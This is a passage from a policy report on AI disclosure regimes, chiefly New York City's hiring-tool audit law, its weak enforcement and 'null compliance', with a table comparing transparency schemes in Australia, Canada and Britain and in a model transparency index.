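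An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, or might have decided that the law does not cover its tool. It might have emailed its notice to applicants, or posted the audit where the students did not find it. It might also have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and kept it secret. Only some of these would break the law, and researchers cannot tell from outside which one applies. The paper uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can count the employers that visibly comply but not those that break the law.

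It is also hard to tell from the published audits whether the tools are fair. Auditors compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it advances 50% of men and 45% of women, the ratio is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9. American employers usually worry when a ratio falls below 0.8, a rule of thumb from discrimination law. Almost all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them. The law does not require a minimum ratio, but employers had good reason to withhold a low one because a rejected applicant could use it in a discrimination lawsuit. A lawsuit could cost much more than the largest possible fine for one continuing violation, which is $547,500 a year.

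City officials had similar trouble. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective", partly because the city handled complaints poorly. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the state's auditors found 17 possible violations at 32 companies, where the city's own staff had found one. A summary of the audit reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) adds that the city had particular difficulty when employers disclosed nothing. A company could therefore make its other violations harder to detect by not making the required disclosures.

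Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had not established an effective system of audits, partly because it left key terms unclear. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) ordered a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees. The council evidently still lacked the information it wanted after three years of compulsory audits.

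### What separates useful disclosure from formal compliance

These cases suggest four features that make disclosure useful: a named recipient, a standard format, outside checking and a consequence for failing to disclose. No government has tested these features one at a time, so the comparison below can show where disclosure failed but not how much each feature contributes.

| Case | Intended reader | Format | Outside checking | Consequence for silence |
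|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency index | Anyone | 100 fixed questions in each edition | Two researchers score each answer | Lower score, bad publicity |
| Australian statements | The public | Set topics, free text | None built in | No fine |
| Canadian register | The public and other departments | Fixed fields | None built in | No fine |
| British records | The public | Detailed template | Mostly the public body's own checks | No fine |
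| New York audits | Job applicants and the public | Set ratios, no central website | An auditor whom the employer hires | Fines, but violations are hard to detect |

Disclosure works better when a particular reader needs the information and can act on it. In the 2025 index, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 29 for the other nine. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask harder questions because they take on some of a model's risks, and they can buy elsewhere if they dislike the answers. Amazon, which also sells mainly to businesses, scored only 39, so having business customers does not guarantee openness. New York's law requires disclosure to job applicants, but they can do little with the information. They have no general right to a human assessment and cannot sue under the law. Their main option is not to apply, which is a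 poor one for someone who needs work.

**A standard format** with fixed questions lets outsiders compare organisations and notice gaps, which Australia's free-text statements make difficult. The format must also specify how organisations measure what they report. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had one language model sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers by topic, using eight reasonable set-ups. Accuracy varied only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the set-up. One set-up's accuracy was 69.6% on all the questions and 79.0% on only those where all eight set-ups agreed. An agency could honestly report either figure as "accuracy". New York's ratios have a similar weakness. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not specify whether auditors should test the tool alone or the whole hiring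 process, so two employers' ratios may measure different things.

Organisations that report on themselves have little reason to record their failures. Yorke also read 37 British and EU documents on checking AI in public services and found that the British ones mostly expect public bodies to check their own use. New York City also relies on its agencies to check themselves. When the comptroller raised this in another report, a city spokesperson told City & State (2026) that the latest annual list contained a record number of tools. That could mean more AI or more honest reporting, and readers can't tell which from the list alone. The comptroller found 17 possible violations where the city had found one, which shows how much a second examiner can find. New York's hiring law does require independent auditors, but they examine only the tools that employers choose to submit, and they often lack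 direct access to the software company's model and training data.

New York's law carries fines, but outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that publishes nothing has broken it. In Australia, every agency the policy covers must publish a statement, even if it uses no AI, so Pan and colleagues could count the 72 that apparently had not. However, those agencies face no fine. A stronger law would require every large employer to publish either an audit or a signed declaration that it uses no tool the law covers, and would penalise employers that publish neither or make a false declaration. An employer could still describe its hiring process in a way that kept its software out of scope, but it would have to do so on the record, where a rejected applicant or an inspector could challenge it.
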